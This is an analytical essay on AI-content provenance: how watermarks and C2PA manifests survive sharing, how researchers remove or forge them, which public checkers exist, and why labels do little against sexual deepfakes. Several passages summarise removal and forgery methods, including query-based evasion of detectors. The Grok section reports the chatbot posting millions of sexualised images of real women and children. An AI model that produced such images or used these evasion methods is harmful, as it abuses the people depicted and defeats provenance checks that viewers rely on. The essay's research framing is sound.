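Here C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose 41 bits out of 48. About 3 in 10 million unmarked images would therefore pass, or about 300 in a billion. *FreqMark* gives a smaller figure, 5.04 × 10⁻⁸, for a threshold of 41, but that is the chance of at least 42 matching bits.

Now suppose the image does have the watermark, and re-encoding flips some of its bits at random.

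| Share of bits flipped | Chance that at least 41 of 48 still match | Chance that all 48 are still right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 15% | 57% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 23% | 0.002% |

The chance of detecting a watermark barely drops with the first few bit errors but then falls steeply, which matters for a picture that passes through several platforms. If each re-encoding flipped 5 percent of the watermark's bits at random, about 17 percent would be wrong after four re-encodings, and the chance of detection would be about 40 percent. Real damage probably builds up more slowly, because the first compression has already removed most of the detail that a second would discard.

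A longer message tolerates more damage. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a test of video watermarks, calculates how many bits must match to keep false matches below 1 in 10,000. A 32-bit message needs 27 matching bits, or 84 percent, while a 96-bit message needs 67, or 70 percent. But a longer message is harder to hide without visibly changing the picture.

All of this assumes that unmarked files behave like coin flips, which they may not. It also leaves open what the decoder should report in doubtful cases. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of its image watermark, treats deciding when to give no answer as a separate problem that a company has to solve before deploying a watermark across the internet.

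### Ordinary handling of images

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of image watermarks so far, tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of processing and attack, using 1,000 images from each of two collections. Many recent watermarks withstood changes typical of everyday handling, including moderate compression, blurring, changes in brightness and small crops. Heavier compression could still seriously damage them.

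Rotating a picture by anything other than a right angle defeated many otherwise sturdy watermarks, because the decoder could no longer line up the pattern. Someone who straightens a crooked picture might therefore destroy a watermark without knowing it was there. Some designs realign the picture first, and these did better.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a watermark survives the kind of handling that the burning-station picture would receive. They generated 500 images and marked them with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that carries a 256-bit message. They then made three copies of each image, one compressed, one cropped and resized, and one altered to imitate a screenshot shared on social media. The decoder recovered at least 90 percent of the bits from each of the 1,500 copies, above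 the 75 percent that the researchers required.

Pixel Seal is among the strongest watermarks available, so others may do worse. The researchers also simulated the damage instead of sending the files through a real messaging app. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that SynthID can withstand screenshots, and with the fake photograph of McConnell, whose watermark was still readable after the image went viral. If nobody has tried to remove a fake's watermark, I expect it to survive being shared on Telegram more often than not.

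### From the watermark back to the manifest

If a generator stores a backup copy of the manifest online, the watermark can carry the reference number that retrieves it. A 48-bit message allows about 281 trillion different numbers, more than enough for this purpose.

Fetching a manifest is harder than detecting a watermark, because the software needs the exact number, not just a similar one. In the table above, when 10 percent of the watermark's bits are flipped, the software detects the watermark 90 percent of the time but reads all 48 bits correctly less than 1 percent of the time. Accepting the nearest number in the repository isn't safe, because it could belong to a different picture. If the repository held a million random numbers and the software accepted any that matched in at least 41 of the 48 bits, an unmarked picture would match at least one about 27 percent of the time. Designers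 can use some of the bits to correct errors, but that leaves fewer for the number.

Even the right manifest may not let a checker conclude much. Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude under favourable conditions. They assumed that a company generates and signs a picture on its own secure servers, adds a watermark and records a fingerprint, and that both the watermark and the fingerprint lead to a stored copy of the manifest. The checker may then find an attached manifest with a matching hash, one with the wrong hash, or none. The watermark and the fingerprint each have five possible results, such as "found, but the stored manifest is missing".

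Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of these results that edits, errors and attacks could produce. Only 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed. Some combinations are much more common than others, so this doesn't mean a third of checks would succeed. They expect that most files, for now, will have no provenance record of any kind.

In 16 of the 20 combinations, the manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The fingerprint alone never produces high confidence, because its matches are only approximate.

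Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the same research, correctly presents the link between watermark and manifest as a way to reach high confidence for more files. The link offers little help on a platform that re-encodes, however, because high confidence still requires an exact match between the hash and the file. If someone deletes only the manifest, the watermark can restore it with full confidence. If Telegram compresses the station picture, the watermark may lead to the right manifest, but the hash will not match and the result falls into the low-confidence group.

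Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and leave the rest to forensic investigators. Their concern is reasonable, since a small edit can change what a picture means without disturbing its watermark. But the recommendation seems too strict for synthetic media on low-moderation platforms. A viewer who learns that OpenAI's tools made a very similar picture has learned most of what matters. Showing the stored original next to the copy would let the viewer look for changes, and Young and colleagues themselves want checking tools to display thumbnails of earlier versions.

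Someone also has to run the repositories. Young and colleagues say that nobody has yet settled how to run them, or whether there should be one central repository or many connected ones. Until this is settled, software that finds a reference number may be unable to determine where to look it up.

### Deliberate removal from images

Watermarks take more effort to remove than manifests, but researchers can now remove them from images most of the time. *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) reports a 94.8 percent success rate across 11 image watermarking systems. The method works from a single watermarked image, such as an attacker might find online, without using the watermark decoder. An AI agent plans the attack, so the person using it would need little expertise.

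Rates like this come from laboratory tests, and companies may keep details of their watermarks secret. *MarkNull* (2026) is more directly relevant because it tested SynthID as Google has deployed it, using 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator and checking the results through Gemini, Google's chatbot. SynthID withstood one of the attacks but failed badly against the more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise rate, and asking a chatbot is an indirect way to detect a watermark, but the result matters because the largest generators share this watermark.

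Abud and colleagues found that the most destructive attacks use another AI model to redraw the picture. Watermarks that a generator builds into the picture as it creates it survived these attacks much better than those that software adds afterwards. SynthID adds its image watermark afterwards, which may make it easier to remove. But this also lets the watermark work with any generator, which presumably made it easier for OpenAI and Nvidia to adopt.

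The best counterargument is that removing a watermark can itself be detected. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found that all six recent attacks it examined left statistical traces in the picture. Detectors trained to recognise a particular attack identified at least 99 percent of its results, with a target of 1 percent false alarms. In a separate check of 750 pictures from five of the attacks, only one picture had lost its watermark, still looked close enough to the original and escaped detection.

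Detecting traces of an attack on a watermark would help a fact-checker who already suspected a picture, but it would be less useful for screening everything on a platform. A detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million ordinary pictures. The detector also has to know which attack to look for, and the paper gives a theoretical argument that an attack need not leave traces at all. A low-moderation platform that doesn't read watermarks is unlikely to run these detectors either.

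Removal therefore works in much the same way wherever the picture ends up. The faker removes the mark once, before posting, and every later copy lacks it. The platform's behaviour matters mostly for fakes whose makers left the mark in.

### Sound, video and text

These results come from still images, and each of the other media has its own difficulties.

The formula for false matches assumes that each bit decoded from an unmarked file is as random as a coin flip, which can fail for audio. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested WavMark, a speech watermark that hides 32 bits in each second, and found that its decoder produced far more zeros than ones on 10,000 genuine recordings. If the expected message also contains many zeros, genuine speech will match it more often than the formula predicts. In the 48-bit example, raising the chance of each bit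 matching from 50 to 60 percent would raise false matches from 300 to about 127,000 per billion. An operator can avoid this error by measuring false matches on a large set of real recordings instead of relying on the formula alone.

Audio watermarks are also easy to remove for someone who knows how. Young and colleagues cite 2025 research that achieved near-perfect removal from speech with little loss of quality.

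A watermark can be easier to recover from video than from a single picture, because the decoder can read the same message from many frames. Suppose re-encoding flips 20 percent of the bits in each frame at random. A majority vote over nine frames would then get only about 2 percent of the bits wrong, so a watermark that is usually lost in a single frame would almost always be found in the clip. The gain is smaller if compression damages the same bits in every frame. But a detector that flagged a 300-frame clip whenever any one frame matched could give up to 300 times as many false matches as it would on single pictures, so it would need a stricter threshold.

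Visible watermarks on video give little protection. Young and colleagues cite reports that tools for removing them from clips made with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, spread online in October 2025.

Provenance marks are weakest in text. A text watermark lies in the choice of words, so it survives copying, forwarding and even retyping without any platform's cooperation. But rewriting the text can weaken or remove the watermark, and people rewrite for innocent reasons as well as dishonest ones. Short texts are also harder to check because they contain fewer word choices to test. Text usually has no manifest either, because C2PA records suit documents such as PDFs, not messages pasted into a chat.

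Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three text watermarks, including an open-source version of SynthID's. They generated 30 texts with each, had a small AI model paraphrase them, and kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. When the decoder had recognised the watermark in the original text, paraphrasing removed it in all 100 cases for one method, all 41 for another and 58 of 59 for SynthID.

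Before anyone edited the texts, the decoders had already missed 70 percent of those marked with one method, 83 percent with another and 80 percent with SynthID. The SynthID decoder also wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human writing.

The 30 texts per method are a small sample, and Google's own system may work better than the open-source version. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a larger comparison of ten watermarks, in which SynthID's detection rate was 99.8 percent on unedited text and 49.8 percent after moderate paraphrasing. After a single rewrite by ChatGPT, every method's detection rate was below 30 percent. Results for unedited text vary widely with the setup, but both studies found that paraphrasing greatly reduces detection.

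### Forged and contradictory records

Marks can be forged as well as removed. A faker might attach a real photograph's record to a synthetic picture, or add an AI mark to a real photograph so that people dismiss it.

Nemecek and colleagues studied images whose watermark and manifest contradict each other. They took the same 500 watermarked AI images and attached manifests that described an ordinary edit and left out the AI origin. All 500 manifests were valid because the C2PA standard doesn't require a signer to state that AI made an image. When the team submitted one of these images to the public Content Credentials checking site, the site described it as edited by a person and did not mention AI. The site did not check for the watermark, which identified the image as AI-generated.

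The site warned that it did not recognise the issuer because the researchers had signed the manifests with their own certificate. A certificate from an approved company would not trigger the warning. The researchers also showed that the contradiction is easy to catch. A program that read both marks together correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including compressed and cropped ones.

In this case, a platform that strips metadata would help viewers, because it would delete the misleading manifest and probably leave the watermark. A viewer who could run the decoder would then get the right answer. The danger is greater when the file arrives intact, for instance as a Telegram "File", and the recipient checks only the manifest.

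Cameras can also sign things they did not photograph. Nikon launched a signing service for its Z6 III camera in August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw within days and later used it to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon confirmed a technical issue on 4 September, suspended the service and said it would invalidate the certificates already issued.

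During the suspension, a photographer whose camera already held a certificate could still sign pictures as long as the camera did not connect to Nikon's online service. Invalidating the certificates also had limited effect, because the common checking tools did not look for cancelled certificates by default. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could, and asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic.

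In 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues submitted the pug picture to two checking tools that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Nikon had cancelled the certificate used to sign it months earlier, in November 2025 by their dating. Adobe's tool accepted the signature and the other rejected it, but neither showed that the certificate had been cancelled.

This case is part of a broader security analysis that used formal methods, which are mathematical models of what an attacker could do. The team identified two guarantees C2PA is meant to provide, which are that a checker should detect tampering with the provenance record and changes to the hashed parts of the file. Neither guarantee holds if the checker accepts a signature made with a stolen or cancelled certificate. The standard makes checking for cancelled certificates optional to protect privacy, since an online query can reveal what someone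 is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of cancelled certificates would be more private, but the standard forbids them.

The team also found that dates and places could be falsified. The manifest's signature protects the file, and a separate timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp without detection, which could make a photograph of an old station fire look like it was taken last night. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the hash did not cover the part of the file that held a photograph's location. The researchers changed the location, and a conforming checker displayed the false one.

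Genuine records can also fail validation. An image from a pilot scheme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, even though the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, although the C2PA specification lets software validate a signature indefinitely if the signature has a trusted timestamp.

C2PA doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to the analysis, but in a September 2025 paper it had already defended its certificate system as a decades-old model that has proved effective in digital communications. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound. They criticise how the standard combines the cryptographic components, and they object to a conformance programme that relies largely on companies' own statements.

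Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining ones. Developers of checking tools can make the most urgent fix, checking for cancelled certificates, without help from the platforms where pictures circulate.

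## Whether viewers can check for themselves

Viewers can check for a watermark without the platform's help. Even if Telegram never reads watermarks, a subscriber's phone or browser still can, because the watermark usually survives re-encoding. This is the strongest answer to platforms that don't participate. The public has had tools to do this since May 2026, but very few marked files are ever checked.

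### The available checkers

Google added a SynthID check to its Gemini chatbot in late 2025. On 19 May 2026 it extended the check to its search products, including Circle to Search, an Android feature that looks up whatever is on the phone's screen. 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* reported that Chrome would follow within weeks, and Indicator confirmed three days later that the check worked in Chrome's built-in version of Gemini. The Gemini app can also read Content Credentials. According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, Google planned to bring this feature to Search and Chrome too, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

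All of these look for marks left by Google's own tools. In October Google opened a separate website, SynthID Detector, previously limited to selected testers. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a way to identify content from Google and its partners. The site reads SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company.

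Most of the other checkers cover one company each. OpenAI's page accepts images, audio and PDFs, and EBU Spotlight describes pages that Meta and TikTok launched over the summer. The French AI company Mistral opened its own page on 2 December, according to its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*.

| Checker | Marks it reads | What people can submit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
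| Gemini, Search and Chrome | Google's SynthID; the Gemini app also reads Content Credentials | Images, video, audio | Google account |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio | Google, Apple or OpenAI account; daily limits |
| OpenAI's page | OpenAI's manifests and SynthID | Images, audio, PDFs | Public page |
| Meta's page | Content Seal, Meta's watermark | Images, audio, video up to 50 MB | Public page |
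| TikTok's page | Manifests and watermarks from ByteDance's tools | Images up to 20 MB, video up to 100 MB | Public preview |
| Mistral's page | Mistral's text watermark and manifests | Text and some file types | Public page |

Someone with a picture of unknown origin would need to upload it at least three times to check for watermarks, once for Google and its partners, once for Meta and once for ByteDance. Those checks would still miss Microsoft's watermark, which is separate according to Ubergizmo's *Is It Real Or AI?* (2026), and any picture made with a tool that adds no watermark.

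SynthID is the nearest thing to a common watermark. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in July. In October, the Detector could read marks from four companies, but ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, was not one of them. Apple has started adding SynthID in iOS 27.2, its latest iPhone software, to pictures from its Image Playground generator and some photos edited with AI, according to Chawake (2026), in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*. But the iPhone has no function for reading the watermark, according to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026).

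### One picture from a Telegram channel

A subscriber who doubts the picture of the burning station in Telegram's Android app can open Circle to Search, long-press the picture and ask whether AI made it. Telegram isn't involved, because the phone works from what is on the screen.

The subscriber will probably be told that Google found no watermark, even if the watermark is intact, because the picture came from ChatGPT. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Gemini recognises only the marks of Google's own tools, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes the same limit for the checks in Search and Chrome. Gemini may also give an opinion. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, which introduced the feature, said that Gemini would check for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning", so a reply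 that the picture looks authentic may be a guess.

A more persistent subscriber saves the picture, signs in to SynthID Detector and uploads it. The site shows either "detected" or "not detected". If the watermark survived Telegram's compression, the site reports that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the picture.

To find out whether that model was OpenAI's, the subscriber uploads the picture to OpenAI's page, which tests separately for a manifest and a watermark. The page finds only the watermark because Telegram's compression removed the manifest. If the poster had sent the picture as a "File", the page could have found both, and the manifest could also have included the model and the time of generation.

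The picture's origin could be recovered, but the most convenient check missed it, and the subscriber had to know which website to try next. The first check would probably have been enough if one of Google's tools had made the picture. A shared decoder in Circle to Search, like the one Google already runs on the Detector's website, would remove this difference.

On a desktop computer, the subscriber could instead open the channel in Chrome and right-click the picture, as the technology news site Beebom describes. Browser extensions can also read marks on web pages, but they can't check pictures inside a phone's Telegram or WhatsApp app. Circle to Search can, because it works on whatever the screen shows. In principle, it could also check a picture from an encrypted chat, since the phone has to decrypt the picture to show it. But the recipient would then be sending a private picture to Google,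 which for an intimate image may be worse than leaving it unchecked.

### How few files get checked

By May, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and had counted 50 million uses of its checks. Even if every check had been of a different marked file, people would have checked at most one in 2,000.

By October, use had grown to about 1 million checks a day and the total of marked images and videos had passed 180 billion, according to Google figures reported by Ubergizmo. The 50 million checks between late 2025 and May average very roughly 300,000 a day, so the daily rate has about tripled. But the marked total also grew by around 80 billion in the 141 days between Google's two announcements, or about 570 million a day, which is roughly 570 newly marked files for every check.

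These ratios are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. Most marked files are probably harmless, and many never leave the account of the person who made them. One check by a fact-checker can also inform thousands of people. A more useful figure would be the share of a deceptive picture's viewers who check it or hear from someone who has, but nobody has published that.

Low-moderation platforms make it harder for viewers to share the result of a check. A person who discovers a fake on X can propose a Community Note, but someone who finds a watermark on a picture in a Telegram channel often has no way to tell the other subscribers, only their own contacts. A check that isn't shared protects only the person who ran it, who was already suspicious.

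### When the check finds nothing

If more fakes carried a mark that checkers can read, negative results would be much more informative, except about people who deliberately choose tools that add no mark. Suppose a viewer thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or synthetic. Of 1,000 such pictures, 500 are synthetic. If a quarter of those carry a readable mark, the checker finds 125 and misses 375. Ignoring false alarms, it finds nothing on 875 pictures, of which 375, or 43 percent, are synthetic. After a negative result, the viewer's estimate that the picture is synthetic therefore falls only from 50 to 43 percent. If 90 percent of the fakes carried a readable mark, it would fall to 9 percent.

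Companies' detectors also miss some content from their own generators. In August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose generators had enough users to fall under a new Californian law. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney, and makers of synthetic voices, music and avatars. Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public tool. After 243 tests, Indicator and WITNESS reported that only one of the other six detectors had identified every image from its own company's generator.

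Indicator summarised this as having "fooled all but one", which is accurate but may make the result sound worse than it is, because a detector that missed a single image would count as fooled. The result also dates from before Google opened its Detector to everyone and before Mistral, one of the 13 companies, released its tool. Still, the testers knew where each image came from and submitted it to the company that had made it, which should be the easiest case.

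According to EBU Spotlight, Reuters found in July that Meta's checker failed on some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. In its own test, EBU Spotlight found that Google's checker missed a Google-made image that had been photographed on a screen.

Google's published accuracy is much better. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which Google's researchers evaluated the SynthID version they offer to partners. Under the most damaging alterations they tried, it caught 99.72 percent of marked images and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of unmarked ones. The next-best method caught 83.37 percent of marked images. Google has published no such rates for the public site, which also receives images that people have altered outside a laboratory.

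Some misses come from the design of the checker. According to OpenAI's API guide, *Content provenance*, its checker returns "not_detected" for an image with a valid manifest from another company, even if that manifest records that AI made the image. The details are elsewhere in the response, so a developer who reads only the headline result will miss them. OpenAI's tools also do not check video. Journalists have tried submitting screenshots of clips instead, according to EBU Spotlight.

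OpenAI lets only approved organisations check text for ChatGPT's watermark, so ordinary readers cannot test a suspicious message. Mistral lets anyone check text, but acknowledges that its checker can miss watermarks and raise false alarms. Watermarking is on by default in its Vibe assistant and off for developers who use its programming interface. Customers who run Mistral's models on their own machines have to set up their own secret keys, so Mistral's public checking page presumably cannot recognise their output.

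Positive results need care too, especially as SynthID spreads to photo editing. This spread makes it less true that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file, as Simons writes. Apple (2026) adds the watermark to photos that people adjust with its AI tools, including one that shifts a picture's perspective and generates only the newly exposed parts. Google has promised that the Detector will be able to read Apple's marks. Once it can, it will give a genuine photograph reframed on an iPhone the same result as one generated entirely by AI. The Detector shows which segments of video and audio carry the watermark, but for images it reports only that there is one.

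### Checking every picture automatically

The low number of checks would matter less if browsers or phones checked every picture and warned viewers. No browser or phone maker appears to have promised this or publicly ruled it out. Google's checks run only when a user asks. Apple adds a watermark that its own phones do not read. OpenAI said in May that it hoped to support checking across companies, but its tools still detect only its own marks.

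Outsiders can't easily build the service either. Google bans automated bulk checking on the Detector's site, and OpenAI sets strict rate limits on its programming interface. Google is testing an interface for detecting AI content with partners such as Shutterstock, Canva and Snap, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026). That could help platforms that want to label AI content, but it won't help someone reading Telegram unless a partner builds a tool for viewers.

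If browsers automatically checked every picture for 100 million people who each saw 200 a day, they would run 20 billion checks a day, about 20,000 times as many as Google handles now. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 20 million wrong warnings a day, or about one per person every five days. Browsers would need a much stricter threshold, which would make them miss more of the watermarks that compression had damaged.

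Where the check runs matters more than the volume. If the browser sends each picture to Google's servers, Google learns what everyone is looking at. The Detector already has a smaller version of this problem. Users have to sign in, and although Google deletes each upload after the result, it keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. That seems acceptable for one picture someone chose to submit, but much less so for everything on their screen.

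Running the decoder on the viewer's own device would protect privacy, but attackers could then extract the decoder and study it. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) measured this risk for text watermarks. When attackers had full access to the detector, rephrasing removed the watermark almost every time, and forgery succeeded in up to 79 percent of attempts. When the detector gave only a yes or no, attackers could forge a watermark no better than chance, but they could still remove one with less damage to the text by trying stronger and stronger changes until one got a "no".

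Each try uses a query, so the paper suggests that rate limits could control this. They would stop someone who wanted to remove watermarks from thousands of files, but not someone with one good fake. An attacker choosing among 16 strengths of alteration could find the weakest one that works in four or five queries by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. OpenAI forbids repeated queries meant to evade a watermark, but the ban will mainly deter people who follow rules.

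*Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, concludes that systems meant for security should not rely on a public detector. It cites the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry project that let outsiders query a watermark detector meant for music players. Researchers repeatedly found that the detector's answers alone were often enough to evade it. There is still a good argument for opening detectors because, as the paper also notes, this lets researchers test attacks properly and compare results.

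For images, keeping yes-or-no watermark detectors private seems too cautious. Attackers can already remove most image watermarks without a decoder, so secrecy would slow determined fakers only a little while making it much harder for honest viewers to check images. Giving everyone the decoder itself is riskier because it could make convincing forgeries easy to produce.

Checking a manifest's signature requires only public information, so a browser could already do it on the device without revealing the picture or helping a forger. It would need to go online only to see whether the certificate has been cancelled. But on a platform that re-encodes images, few manifests would be left to check.

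Automatic checking would also give a few companies a good deal of power over what counts as authentic. Apple's plans show how this could work. AppleInsider's *Apple Reference Image is a new way to authenticate iPhone photography* (2026) describes a feature that provides evidence that a picture came from a physical iPhone camera. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* concluded from code in a test version of iOS 27 that Apple would receive sensor data, a hash and the verdict, but not the raw photo. It also found that Apple could revoke a sensor's past authentications, and that the system did not use C2PA. Revocation is sensible when someone has compromised a camera, as Nikon's case showed. But it also means that Apple could invalidate a photographer's evidence, and that nobody outside Apple could check that decision the way they can check a C2PA signature.

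## Which harms a mark can reach

A viewer who checks a file for marks can learn only that AI made or altered it. That knowledge defeats a hoax about a burning station, because the hoax works only if people believe it. It helps a girl much less when her classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, because they know it is fake. It also comes too late for someone who has already sent money to a caller who used a cloned voice.

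### Sexual images that nobody mistakes for real

The Grok scandal of early 2026 came close to a test of perfect labelling. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X that users could ask to alter photographs. From late December 2025, large numbers of users asked it to undress women and children, and it posted the results publicly. Anyone who saw the pictures there could tell that an AI system had made them.

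In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which implies a total of just over 3 million. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children and covered two more days.

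The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found no xAI image watermark in November 2025. On X this hardly mattered, because the name of Grok's account showed where every picture it posted came from. One woman replied to a sexualised image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission", an objection that did not depend on anyone mistaking the picture for a photograph. According to PetaPixel, X began putting a "Manipulated media" warning on doctored posts in late January, but viewers of Grok's pictures already knew they were manipulated.

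A label could still help in some cases. A copy saved from X and posted elsewhere no longer has Grok's name beside it, so strangers may think it is real. A blackmailer also benefits if the victim fears others will believe the picture. A mark that anyone could read would let the victim prove it is fake, though they would still be humiliated.

Restricting the tool had a clearer effect. X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January, and a week later it said the Grok account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured how often Grok still produced abusive images. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and analysed the roughly 50,000 in which it produced an image. An AI model flagged likely abuse, and a researcher reviewed every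 flagged case. In about 3 percent of the analysed conversations, someone explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied.

The January estimates used broader definitions, so we can't calculate the effect of the restrictions by comparing them with this figure. But the definitions alone probably don't explain a fall from at least 41 percent to 3 percent. Users evaded the rules with small edits, such as opening a shirt, making a dress transparent or changing a pose. Only about 5 percent of the abusive conversations involved requests for swimwear, the example X had named in its new rule. Nine people accounted for about 310 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, so suspending a few accounts would probably have prevented more abuse than labelling every picture.

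Fontana and colleagues also explain why Grok differed from earlier tools. Making and publishing a fake nude used to require a generator, a photograph, a private place to work and a separate site to post it. On X, it took a single request. X needed no watermark to recognise the images because its own chatbot had made them, and X could have refused the requests. Removing the images afterwards was less effective. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cites the Center's finding that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January.

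Telegram has a larger and more durable trade in such images. A "nudify" service alters an ordinary photograph so that the person in it appears naked, and many run as Telegram bots, automated accounts that users operate from a menu. Jarvis, in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, reviewed public bots for the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, in June 2026. A new user typically gets free credits, uploads a photograph, chooses an effect and receives the result in the chat. Users can buy more credits or earn them by recruiting others. One bot displayed almost 60,000 monthly users.

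When Telegram removes a bot, the operator often loses very little, because the website, payment system and image generator usually run elsewhere and the website can send customers to a replacement. Some bots had numbers in their names, such as 34, 35 and 36, which suggests how often their operators had started again. AI Forensics' *Harassment As Infrastructure* shows that Telegram groups can also recover quickly. It covers 2.8 million messages from 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels, in which 24,671 accounts posted at least once. Telegram closed several of the groups during the study, and they reopened under the same names within hours.

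A label would do almost nothing in these Telegram groups, because the members have asked for fakes and know what they are getting. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* reports that members also exchange prompts for manipulating images with Grok and Google's Gemini, so some of the pictures may carry marks. For those marks to help, Telegram would have to look for them and remove the pictures.

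Large platforms affect the trade in nudify apps mainly by sending it customers. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that the two platforms directed more than 5.7 million users to these apps between December 2025 and March 2026. YouTube and X could remove links to these apps and advertisements for them without any provenance technology.

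Fingerprints are more useful than labels against abuse images. In late 2025 someone tried to extort a British secondary school with AI-generated abuse images of its pupils. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, classified 150 of them as illegal and stored their fingerprints so that participating services could recognise copies. This works whichever tool made the image, but it doesn't stop sharing on services that don't check images against the fingerprints.

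A mark might also help investigators find the person responsible. In *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026) propose hiding a signed code for the user's identity in each generated picture. Software would decode it only after a classifier had flagged the post as harmful. They note that company logs can't identify people who run open-source tools on their own computers. The hidden code has the same weakness, because those people can leave it out. It would also put an identity code in the pictures of many people who had done nothing wrong.

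### Why open-weight models are hard to mark

Many sexual fakes come from models that people run themselves. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where some users post photographs and others turn them into pornography. They identified 24,105 sexual fakes posted over 41 days in early 2026. A commercial detector attributed 42 percent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15 percent to Flux, and two-thirds of the videos to Alibaba's Wan. People can download models from all three families.

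These shares are classifier estimates, and they exclude pictures in which AI altered only the clothing. The board also probably attracts people with the skill to run their own models, so its users may differ from a Telegram bot's customers. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a wider range of tools, from ordinary photo editors and paid bots to open-weight models with adapters, which are small add-on files that specialise a model, for example in one woman's face.

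When ChatGPT makes a picture, OpenAI's servers add the marks before the user receives the file. Someone who downloads a model can delete any step that adds a watermark. Developers can avoid this for text by training the watermark into the model itself, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. However, people who make sexual fakes often train their models further, which changes the weights that produce the watermark and may weaken it. Developers also cannot add a watermark to copies that people downloaded years ago.

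Recalling an open-weight model is close to impossible. Cui and colleagues found that 4chan users got nearly all their models for generating sexual content from a single archive site. Of the archive's models, 63 percent had been deleted at least once from their original host but could still be downloaded.

Manifests raise a different problem, because signing one requires a private key. If a developer included its own key in the download, anyone could extract it and sign any file in the developer's name. If users had to sign with their own certificates, those who wanted to deceive wouldn't sign.

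Open-source watermarks help people who are willing to mark their output. Mistral released one for text in the summer of 2026, working with developers of the software that runs open models, and designed it to slow the models down as little as possible. A small company that offers an open-weight model no longer has to invent its own watermark. If the company runs the model itself, users can't remove the watermarking step, so the company can mark the model's output as reliably as OpenAI marks ChatGPT's.

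The need for secret keys limits the benefit of an open-source watermark. If every user had the same key, anyone could study the watermark or forge it. If users had separate keys, as Mistral's self-hosting customers do, an outsider with a suspicious text wouldn't know which key to test. A shared register of keys could solve this for companies, but not for anonymous users.

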